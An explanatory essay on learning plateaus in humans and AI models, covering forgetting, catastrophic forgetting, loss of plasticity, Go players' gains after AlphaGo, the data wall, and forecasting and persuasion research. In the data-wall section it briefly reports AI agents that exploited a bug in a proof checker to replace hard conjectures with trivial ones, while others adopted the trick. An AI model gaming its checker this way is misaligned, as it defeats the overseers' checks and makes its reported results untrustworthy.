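His later essay in Astral Codex Ten partly attributes the plateau to this kind of decay. Suppose a doctor sees five diseases about once a week, another five about once a month and another five about once a year. If her memories last only a week without a reminder, she will never know more than about five diseases. A doctor whose memories last a month will know ten, and one whose memories last a year will know fifteen. Each reaches her level quickly and stays there for the rest of her career.

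People can counter forgetting by reviewing what they know, but this takes time. One reader of Astral Codex Ten studied for a medical licensing exam with flashcards and could keep up with at most 150 to 200 new cards a day on top of about 1,200 reviews of old ones. Once reviews fill the day, a student has no time to add cards.

Memories usually last longer after each review, however, so forgetting alone shouldn't stop doctors from slowly building up permanent knowledge and improving. Alexander therefore adds another explanation, interference, in which similar memories blur together. This is why he finds yttrium and ytterbium harder to tell apart than gold and silver. A doctor might start to confuse symptoms after learning ten diseases, yet still learn Spanish or karate as easily as anyone else.

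Psychologists have demonstrated interference in experiments, but Alexander's evidence that it limits a career is thin. An acquaintance of his could memorise only twenty words a day in one language, but could learn twenty a day in each of two languages at once. Alexander concedes that how much a person can learn in a day may have little to do with how much she can know after twenty years. Some memories also fit neither the forgetting nor the interference explanation. He still remembers the Hebrew for "master of ceremonies" from a children's book, although he thought the phrase useless and tried not to learn it.

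### Testing the idea on surgeons

In the simplest model of decay, a learner gains a fixed amount of knowledge a each year and loses a fixed share δ (delta) of what she already knows:

knowledge next year = knowledge now + a − δ × knowledge now

If a learner gains *a* facts a year and forgets a fraction δ of what she knows each year, her knowledge levels off at *a*/δ facts, where the loss equals the gain. Someone who learns 100 facts a year and forgets 20 percent of what she knows each year levels off at 500 facts. Starting from nothing, she gains 100 facts in the first year, 80 in the second and 64 in the third, with each gain 80 percent of the one before.

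If the model is right, the surgery residents' yearly gains in exam scores should also shrink by a constant ratio. We can test this by calculating the ratio from their first two gains and checking whether the later gains match it.

| Between exams | Gain, Alexander's data | Predicted by decay | Gain, 2026 data | Predicted by decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 94 | 94 | 98 | 98 |
| 2 and 3 | 50 | 50 | 59 | 59 |
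| 3 and 4 | 22 | 27 | 22 | 36 |
| 4 and 5 | 5 | 14 | 9 | 21 |

The gains fall faster than the model predicts in both sets of data. In psychiatry, after gains of 73 and 49 points, the model predicts a third gain of 33, but residents gained only 13. Under the model, surgeons would also have to lose 47 percent of their knowledge every year, which seems too much for people who use it daily. Forgetting alone therefore does not explain the plateau.

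Letting memories become more durable with review would make the model fit worse, because residents would forget less each year and their gains would shrink more slowly. The model needs something that slows learning more as knowledge grows, which interference could do. In Alexander's data, each extra point of knowledge cut the following year's gain by 0.47 points early in training, then by 0.56 and finally by 0.77. We would expect this increase if knowing more similar facts made each new fact harder to keep.

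If interference causes forgetting, extra study helps less than the decay model implies. Under decay alone, a doctor who learns twice as much each year levels off at twice the knowledge. If interference makes her yearly loss grow with the square of what she knows, doubling what she learns each year raises the plateau by only 41 percent.

But a modest fall in how much residents learn each year would fit the scores just as well. If the share they forget stays at 47 percent, a fall of at most 12 percent by the last year would be enough. They might be studying less or meeting fewer unfamiliar cases. We can't distinguish these explanations from interference with only five average scores.

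### Stability and plasticity

When a learner stores new information in the same place as old information, it forgets the old if it changes too easily. Restricting change protects the old information, but too much restriction prevents new learning. Inductive Bias' *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* traces this "stability–plasticity dilemma" to work by Stephen Grossberg in the 1980s.

Suppose a commuter keeps a running estimate of how long her journey takes, and each day moves it a fixed fraction of the way toward that day's time. The journey has long taken 20 minutes, but roadworks now make it 30. If the fraction is 10 percent, her estimate reaches 29.9 minutes after 50 days. If it is 1 percent, her estimate is only about 24 minutes. The smaller fraction would have been better if the road had stayed the same, because one unusual day would hardly have moved her estimate.

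With a single estimate, any weight she gives to new experience must come from the old. After 50 days at 10 percent, the old journey times contribute 0.5 percent of the estimate and the new ones 99.5 percent. At 1 percent, the old times contribute about 60 percent and the new ones about 40. A learner with many separate memories is less constrained, because it can change one and leave the others alone.

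### Sensitive periods in childhood

Brains seem to be more plastic early in life. A sensitive period is a stage of development when experience shapes an ability more easily than it does later. Language is the best-known example. According to *Beyond age*, the prevailing view is that people must start a second language early to master it, and that those who start later typically fall short of native speakers. The effect may extend to how people see speech. *Age-related sensitive periods influence visual language discrimination in adults* found that the age at which adults had learned English influenced how well they could tell languages apart by sight.

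A decline with age does not by itself show that a sensitive period has closed. If final skill fell by one point for every year a learner delayed starting, people who began at 25 would do much worse than people who began at 5, but no particular age would mark the end of a sensitive period. The stricter hypothesis of a critical period predicts that the slope of the decline changes at a certain age. Vanhove (2013), in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, reanalysed two datasets that other researchers had offered as evidence for a critical period. He fitted lines whose slope could change at a particular age. The predicted changes did not appear consistently across languages, and he concluded that no critical period governs second-language learning.

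Researchers still disagree, and *The Effects of Cognitive Fatigue and Articulatory Suppression on Statistical Language Learning* cites work on both sides. It lists several possible reasons for children's advantage besides greater plasticity. Children may get more years of exposure, care more about sounding like their friends, or have less interference from a first language they have not yet mastered. If interference is the main reason, adults struggle because they already know their first language well.

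The comparison with native speakers also depends on which native speakers are tested. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* compares two groups of native English speakers who took the same grammar test. The normal range was 83 to 100 in a group roughly representative of the British population, and 89 to 100 in a group with about two more years of education on average. A late learner who scored 85 would count as native-like compared with the first group but deficient compared with the second.

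Sensitive periods are a poor explanation for the residents' plateau, because surgeons start training as adults and still learn quickly at first. Adults can also relearn very basic skills. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the AI researcher Khurram Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can learn to do it again by watching their feet.

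### Catastrophic forgetting

Artificial neural networks have a more severe form of the same problem. A network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another. Training on a new task changes the weights to reduce the error on that task, and nothing in the ordinary procedure protects earlier learning. Researchers call the resulting collapse catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and large language models have it too.

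Even a network with two weights can forget an old task when it learns a new one. Suppose both weights equal 1 and the output is the sum of the weights whose inputs are on. With both inputs on, the output is 2, which is correct. The next task is to output 3 when only the first input is on. Training raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1, because the second input is off. The network now performs the new task correctly, but with both inputs on it outputs 4 instead of 2.

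Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, so the network had enough capacity, but the training procedure failed to find suitable weights.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes four main families of remedies. Engineers can mix old examples with the new ones, which is called replay. They can allow only changes that leave earlier answers the same. In the two-weight network, this means lowering one weight by as much as the other rises, which gives exactly 3 and −1. Engineers can also give each task its own part of the network, or penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks.

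People do not forget their French after an afternoon of studying Spanish. Alexander suggests that ordinary human forgetting may be a milder form of the same problem, but this is only an analogy.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and the 1,000 kinds they used allow about half a million such pairs. For each pair, a network trained on 1,200 pictures and was tested on 200 others. It then moved on to the next pair, keeping its weights except those leading into its two output units, which the researchers reset.

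The network classified up to 88 percent of test pictures correctly in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports a fall from 89 to 77 percent. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, and each test covered only the current pair, so neither difficulty nor forgetting can explain the decline.

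The problem can arise even when the task never changes. In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by trial and error. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing on every attempt.

Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the failing networks were dead, meaning that they output zero for every example. Training cannot repair a dead unit because the error signal that would adjust its incoming weights is also zero. In a test on handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks. The weights also grew, which can slow learning, and more of the surviving units became redundant.

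Continual backpropagation, a remedy for lost plasticity, resets a few of the least-used units during training. Each reset unit gets fresh random incoming weights, like those of a new network. Its outgoing weights start at zero, so the reset does not abruptly disturb what the rest of the network has learned. The program cannot reset the unit again until it has had time to become useful. Very few resets are necessary. In one experiment, the program replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates.

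With this change, networks kept their ability to learn throughout the experiments, including all 5,000 tasks with the picture pairs. A simple penalty on large weights also worked well on the picture pairs but was less effective in some other tests. Dohare and colleagues conclude that loss of plasticity is not intrinsic to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers.

This is good evidence for the design account in machines, because the learning rule changed while the network's size and data stayed the same. The networks kept their ability to learn new pairs, but the experiment did not test whether they remembered the old ones. Nobody has shown that adult brains lose plasticity for similar reasons.

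### Continual learning in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, developers who wanted to add a lot of new data to a model usually trained a new one from scratch. Hou and colleagues describe a practical alternative that temporarily raises the learning rate and replays a small amount of old text. With this method, language models with up to 10 billion weights learned from new text with almost no drop in performance on the old text.

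Researchers have also found that models forget less when they train on their own attempts than when they copy someone else's answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses this to teach a model from expert examples. The model first attempts a problem without help. A version of the model with an expert's solution in its prompt then scores each word of the attempt, and training moves the unaided model toward those scores. Because the guided version still writes much like the original, the model can learn the skill without changing much else.

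One model learned in turn to answer chemistry questions, use software tools and reason about medical cases, and it kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary training, its performance on each task dropped as soon as it began the next one. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a model learning a programming task. But three skills are few, and loss of plasticity may appear only after many more.

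Individual facts have proved harder to retain. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on twenty invented facts, one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. By the end, the model could answer only 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen facts when the training data repeated each fact word for word, but 46 percent when the data expressed each fact in 24 different ways.

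How much the model forgot depended on how it learned the later facts. In a separate test, the researchers taught it one fact and then ten more. It could answer 44 to 48 percent of questions about the original fact if the ten came with varied examples, and 8 to 9 percent if they came as repeated statements. How it had learned the original fact made no clear difference. This is interference in Alexander's sense, because later learning caused the forgetting.

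The old facts had not disappeared entirely. O'Neill and colleagues looked at cases in which the model failed every question about a fact after training on repeated statements. Learning the fact had originally raised the probability the model assigned to a sentence stating it, and typically 69 percent of that increase remained.

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting in language models to the weights that produce words rarely found in the new training text. Changing one line of the training code removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights.

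Continual learning also has practical uses. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, which made 25 versions of its products in that time. The models had to learn about each new version without getting worse at the older ones, and Bosch's machines produce too much data to store it all. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives.

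Many developers avoid the problem by storing new knowledge outside the weights, in notes or libraries of skills that the model consults, so it can learn from experience without overwriting anything. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from trial and error and a co-author of the 2024 plasticity study, thinks this approach misses the most important part of learning. He argues that a model forms new concepts by changing its weights, and that it should keep doing so after people start using it.

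Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He and Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, would give every weight its own learning speed, which the network itself would learn. Most weights would hardly move in response to a new example, while a few would change quickly. A network with billions of weights can be stable in most places and plastic in others, so it can escape the trade-off that the commuter faced with her single estimate. The network would also keep generating new units and testing whether they help, as in continual backpropagation.

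Javed does not expect this to work on existing models, because a network would have to learn its learning speeds from the start of training. The method is still a plan, supported by experiments on much smaller networks, but they hope to have it working within a couple of years.

### Must every finite learner forget?

On the design account, engineers can remove the plateau by changing the learning rule. The opposing view is that every finite learner faces some trade-off between old and new knowledge. For example, a memory of a million bits cannot hold the answers to two million unrelated yes-or-no questions under any learning rule.

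Sutton and Javed accept a version of this. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is always far more complex than any learner in it, if only because it contains many other learners. Every learner must therefore rely on rough approximations suited to the part of the world it is in, and revise them when it moves on. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that such a learner has to choose what to keep and what to forget. Bigger computers may not remove the problem, because they also let a learner observe the world in more detail.

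This is compatible with Sutton's claim about a cure, because a learner can stop losing useful knowledge by accident and still have to discard some of it deliberately. How much it must discard depends on how far the world can be compressed. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis", according to which different AI models are converging on the same representation of reality. If a learner can learn the rules that generate its experience, it does not have to store every detail.

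Limited storage probably doesn't explain the plateaus described so far, since people come nowhere near filling their memories. The language model that lost most of its nineteen facts had 4 billion weights, and each fact was a single sentence. People and the model both forget long before their storage is full, so a better design should help both. If storage did become the limit for a machine, engineers could add more.

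A learner that forgets nothing can still plateau if the world keeps changing. If 10 percent of medical facts went out of date every year, a doctor with a perfect memory would level off once her useful knowledge reached ten times what she learned in a year. Faster learning would raise that plateau, so a machine that learned a hundred times as much each year could level off a hundred times higher, provided there was that much to learn.

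## Limits of data: experience, teaching and feedback

Even a learner that forgets nothing stops improving when it has nothing new to learn from. On the data account, this is why people level off. A doctor who has seen a common disease hundreds of times learns little from the next case. If she never hears what happened to a patient after discharge, she cannot learn whether her treatment worked.

The forum essay *Limits to Learning* extends this view to every intelligence, natural or artificial. It points out that for most of history most people could not read because no one had taught them, though their brains were as capable of it as ours. It also suggests that early access to the next fifty years of research papers might help a person more than an IQ of 200 would.

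### Deliberate practice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson thought people stop improving when they stop practising in the right way. The blogger Lynette illustrates his theory in *Leveling Up Or Leveling Off?* with a tennis player who learns enough to enjoy games with friends and after that only plays games. To improve further, she needs what Ericsson called deliberate practice. A coach finds a fault in, say, her grip, shows her a better grip, and marks the racket so she can check her hand after every swing. Once the new grip is automatic, they move on to the next fault. Ericsson believed that without such practice she would stagnate or slowly get worse, however many games she played.

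Practice explains only part of the difference in performance between people. Lynette cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools many others, in which deliberate practice accounted for 11 percent of the variance in performance. The figure was more than 20 percent in fields like music and chess, but only 1 percent in professions such as programming and selling insurance. At 11 percent, someone who practises one standard deviation more than average should perform about a third of a standard deviation better than average, and at 1 percent, only a tenth.

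These figures are evidence against the idea that practice explains everything, but they do not measure how much practice would help someone who has stopped improving. If nobody in an office practises selling, practice cannot explain why some people there sell more than others, but it might still improve everyone's sales. The figures can also exaggerate the effect of practice, since talented people may practise more because they enjoy their success.

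Lynette suggests that practice matters less in the professions because they have no well-tested techniques to practise. Musicians and chess players have refined their training methods over generations, whereas a doctor may not know which skills she needs to improve to save more patients.

### Inventing a better method

People without a teacher sometimes find a better technique themselves. Lynette describes a participant in an early study of deliberate practice who could at first remember a string of seven digits. He learned to remember 18 by grouping them, then stalled until he invented a second system, for remembering the groups. After more than 200 hours of practice he could remember nearly 80 digits.

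His brain could evidently handle far more than 18 digits, so his method caused the plateau. In *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, Wayne Gray and John Lindstedt found other plateaus that ended when a learner discovered a better method.

Learning a method is much easier than inventing it. Newton had to invent calculus, but secondary schools now teach it. Chess players have also improved, with each of four generations choosing the best move more often than the one before. But players in every generation declined with age. Lynette concludes that the brain's limits probably explain most of an individual's plateau, but that better techniques can raise the level at which people level off.

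### Go before and after AlphaGo

The board game Go provides a better test, because professional players suddenly gained a new source of teaching. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and programs of similar strength became freely available in 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021.

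They scored each move with KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. The score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 55 percent chance of winning and the human's gave 52 percent, the human's move scored 97. The analysis also adjusted for differences between players, so that the arrival of stronger players would not look like an improvement in everyone's play.

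The scores stayed nearly flat from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Players' brains cannot have changed much in so short a time, so the old plateau was not the highest level a human brain could reach. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, reached a similar conclusion after losing to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his remark that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

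Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured how much professional Go players improved, using 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. Before strong programs became available, the average human move left a player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. Afterwards this gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30 percent. Players of all levels improved, but younger and weaker ones improved most. Professionals are not allowed to use programs during a match, so the gains came from what they had learned beforehand.

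Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40 percent of human moves matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the other 60 percent also rose.
- By move 21, 99 percent of games had departed from every earlier game in the database, so players could hardly have memorised the best replies. Their moves between 21 and 50 still improved.
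- Players also responded better when an opponent had just made a move that KataGo would not have chosen.

Memorisation may explain some of the improvement, but these results are strong evidence that players had also learned to judge positions better.

KataGo rates a move by how the game would probably go if a program as strong as itself finished it, so a move it rates higher might be no better for a human who cannot follow it up. But Choi and colleagues found that better moves by this kind of measure did help players win.

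### What Go players had lacked

Professionals kept trying new ideas during the plateau, even though it looks like a shortage of them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) traced the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. Players invented many radically new openings in the 1930s. Variety increased again in the 1970s and 1980s, and around 1985 one opening quickly displaced many others. Openings therefore changed considerably during the decades when Shin and colleagues found almost no improvement. The arrival of strong programs, by contrast, changed the first two moves only modestly and briefly.

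Other aspects of style were changing before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fate of each group of stones depends on what happens elsewhere on the board. This "tension" was fairly stable in professional games from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008 and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Beginners' games have more tension than masters' games, so it measures style rather than skill.

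Professionals seem to have lacked a reliable way to tell good ideas from bad ones. Beheim describes a reply that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised it, and it disappeared from professional play. Players had little evidence about a move besides such opinions and the results of games, which also depend on hundreds of other moves.

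The scores of new moves support this explanation. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that departed from every recorded sequence. Before strong programs existed, these moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was only 0.09 points. Players also experimented more, leaving known sequences earlier than the previous trend would suggest.

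The timing of the improvement is further evidence that feedback mattered. AlphaGo's published games showed players what it did, but not how it would answer a different move. Leela Zero, a free program released in October 2017, let them try any move and see the program's estimate of their chance of winning. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. Their play hardly improved in the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release, but improved markedly afterwards. Professionals who were doing military service and had no access to the programs did not improve. They presumably also had less time to study Go, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of access.

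People had been slowly improving at Go without the help of programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that over 300 years of recorded games, human moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor. The agreement rose steeply after 2017.

Even with better feedback, the Korean professionals improved mainly in the first 50 moves of a game. Between moves 51 and 140, they remained as far behind the program as before. Positions at that stage may vary too much for a lesson from one game to help in the next, or good moves may require more calculation than people can manage. In the games Choi and colleagues studied, an average gap of about 1.7 percentage points remained. Players may have closed more of it since, but the hardware and design accounts could explain much of what is left.

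Chess players improved more gradually. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found fairly steady improvement over four decades. The neural-network programs of the late 2010s made no clear difference to the best players. By then, these players had been training for about twenty years with programs as strong as any human, so they had less to gain than Go players did.

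Earlier chess computers had helped weaker players in a different way. Gaessler and Piezunka found in *Training with AI* (2023) that the computers helped people improve by replacing human training partners, who were scarce. The first computers were much weaker than the best humans, but they were still useful to people who had nobody to play.

### The data wall

AI models that learn from human writing may run short of text, a problem often called the data wall. Models have grown faster than the supply of new text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. One large filtered collection contains three trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At an exponent of 0.1, a model trained on all of it would need about three quadrillion tokens to halve its removable error.

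Models can write more training text themselves, but training them repeatedly on their own output without selecting the good examples can make them stop improving or get worse. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem in 5 percent of its attempts. If it trains on everything it writes, 95 percent of its examples are wrong, and nothing in the training favours the right ones.

A model can improve by training on its own answers if a program can check them. If the model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts, a hundred independent attempts have a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one correct solution. Developers can train the model on the solutions that pass, so that it succeeds more often, and then give it harder problems. The check supplies information the model did not have, just as Leela Zero did for Go players. Self-play in board games relies on a similar cycle, in which the rules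 determine who has won.

Developers also create practice tasks in which a model acts in a simulated environment and receives a score. According to Genewein and colleagues, training that often consists of such tasks has begun to match and overtake learning from large collections of text in its use of computing power. They think the data wall may therefore slow progress but not stop it.

These methods work only where the model sometimes succeeds and the check is sound. If the model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, a hundred attempts will almost certainly produce nothing to learn from. A faulty check can be worse than none. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others adopted the trick. Training on those "proofs"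 would have taught a model to cheat. Many other subjects have no quick check. For example, it can take years to find out whether a business plan or a medical treatment has worked.

### Outplaying the players in the training data

A model can sometimes surpass the people it learned from without any outside check on its output. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in records of online chess games. The training data contained only the written moves and results, not the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another from those up to 1,300, and a third from those up to 1,500. Each played 300 games against a chess program set to three strengths.

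The models trained only on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, well above anyone in their training data. The model with a limit of 1,500 did not surpass the best players in its data.

The improvement depended on how the models chose their moves. A model gives each possible move a probability. If it picks moves at random according to those probabilities, it plays like a mixture of the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, such a model cannot do better than the best of those people. But lowering a parameter called temperature can make the model nearly always choose the most probable move, which works like a majority vote among the players.

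Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in a position, and 6 percent choose each of ten bad moves. A player picked at random finds the best move 40 percent of the time, but the vote always selects it. If 60 percent of players choose the same bad move in another position, the vote always selects that move. Voting removes the mistakes that players make individually and keeps those that most of them share.

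At the low temperature, the model limited to 1,000 chose a strong chess program's top move 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues infer that most of its advantage came from avoiding blunders at critical moments.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its training data had too little variety. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player in the same way. The players' choices in common positions did become less varied as the rating limit rose, which fits this explanation, but three models are too few to establish it. They add that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of human experts.

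### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, argues that models trained mainly on human work may be able to recombine the concepts in their training data but not discover fundamentally new ones. This hypothesis is called the "abstraction barrier". Lerchner thinks that such discovery requires an agent that has its own experiences and can connect symbols to physical reality. Without such experience, a model might be much faster and better informed than any person but still have only ideas that a person could have had.

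Genewein and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

This is plausible, but no human made that leap either. More than two centuries passed between Newton's theory of gravitation and Einstein's, and many people contributed experiments and mathematics in between. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, from the knowledge of Newton's time to Newton's theory.

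Part of that step is finding patterns in data. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth, and takes 11.86 years to orbit it. The cube of 5.2 and the square of 11.86 are both about 141, and the same rule holds for the other planets. Johannes Kepler published this rule before Newton was born, and a simple program could find it in a table of distances and times. But gravity is not part of the rule. Newton also had to see that whatever keeps Jupiter in its orbit makes apples fall. The abstraction barrier is about this kind of step, and the thought experiment offers only an intuition that a model could not take it.

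Game-playing programs have found ideas that people lacked, which is evidence against the view that a machine can never have a useful idea before people do. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses this move as an example of knowledge that only machines had. However, people had already reduced Go to exact rules and symbols. The same is true of mathematics, where AI systems proved major new results in 2026. Lerchner's claim is about forming concepts from raw observations of the world, which neither achievement required.

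### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton proposed a way past the limits of human data in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a system trained to imitate human reasoning will inherit the mistakes in that reasoning. A system trained on the reasoning of experts 300 years ago, for example, would have approached physics in Newton's terms. To overturn such assumptions, a system has to make predictions, act on them and observe what happens.

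Silver and Sutton therefore want AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years rather than in short, separate conversations. The rewards would come from measurable results instead of a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant, for instance, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. They give AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, as an early example. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then produced a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

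If Lerchner is right that new concepts must come from contact with the world, this approach could supply some of that contact. But even a very fast learner has to wait for physical processes to finish. Genewein and colleagues add that nobody can simulate new organisms or long-term weather precisely enough to replace observation. A thousand copies of a system could run a thousand five-year drug trials at once, but the results would still take five years, and twenty trials that each depended on the results of the last would take a century.

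## Limits of the task: how much room lies above human performance

Even with unlimited data, a learner stops improving at a task once it reaches the best possible performance. A person who calls coin tosses is right half the time, both on the first day and after forty years of practice. On the task account, much human work is more like calling coin tosses than it looks. People level off because the task leaves little room for improvement, so a far more capable machine would level off at about the same place.

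The account is clearly right about noughts and crosses, and it may be right about the death rates of hospital patients. It threatens the argument for superintelligence only if it also holds for a large share of important tasks.

### Forecasting

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that many tasks leave little room above human performance. They think people's most important limitation is speed, which matters in chess but not in most real work. In many other areas, including forecasting and persuasion, they say the irreducible error is high and trained people are already close to it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

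Suppose all the available evidence gives a candidate a 70 percent chance of winning. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if she loses, for an average of 0.21, which is the irreducible error. Someone who says 60 percent averages 0.22.

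A misjudgement of ten percentage points therefore adds only 0.01 to the score, and detecting it would take several hundred such questions. But a trader who knows the true chance could pay 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the candidate wins, and make an average profit of 17 percent. So forecasters whose scores are close to the irreducible error can still have valuable room for improvement.

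The irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster knows. If a private poll could separate races with a 95 percent chance from races with a 20 percent chance, the perfect forecaster's average score would drop from 0.21 to about 0.085.

In July 2026 several AI systems reached the level of the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters and ranked above the median superforecast on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions often concern unusual events, for which past frequencies are less helpful.

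The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable over time and plans to collect new human forecasts.

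The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving its professional forecasters and the AI systems the same new questions. The scores below compare a team of the best bots with a team of professionals, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The scores come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% confidence interval |
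|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – |

The bots nearly caught up within a year, and the remaining gap is far too small to be significant. But four of the ten professionals each still beat every bot in the summer of 2026.

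So far, these results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they also fit the opposite view, because a system that is about to overtake people must first match them. If the bots still only match the professionals after several more years of progress in AI, the task account will have much better support.

ForecastBench's market questions include the current market price, so any forecaster can match the market by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any of 527 forecasters, human or AI, had beaten the market. After correcting for the number of tests, none demonstrably had, and 442 had done worse. Either the prices' error is close to the irreducible error, or all these forecasters miss the same things.

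People who run forecasting companies report that their systems beat the markets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Someone making only fair bets would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this, so luck is an unlikely explanation unless tens of thousands of people tried. If the report is accurate, Kalshi's prices left a lot of room for improvement. But a program can also profit by reacting to news a few seconds before other traders, which takes speed rather than better judgement.

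### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion gives much less support to the idea that people are near a limit. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. They could choose their issues and research them in advance, had hours of practice, and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the AI systems moved people's views about 5 points further than the debaters and canvassers did.

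The researchers then gave the experts a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The experts still lost, but they tied with the AI when the researchers made it reply at human speed and with messages of human length. The AI's advantage seems to have come from presenting more information in less time.

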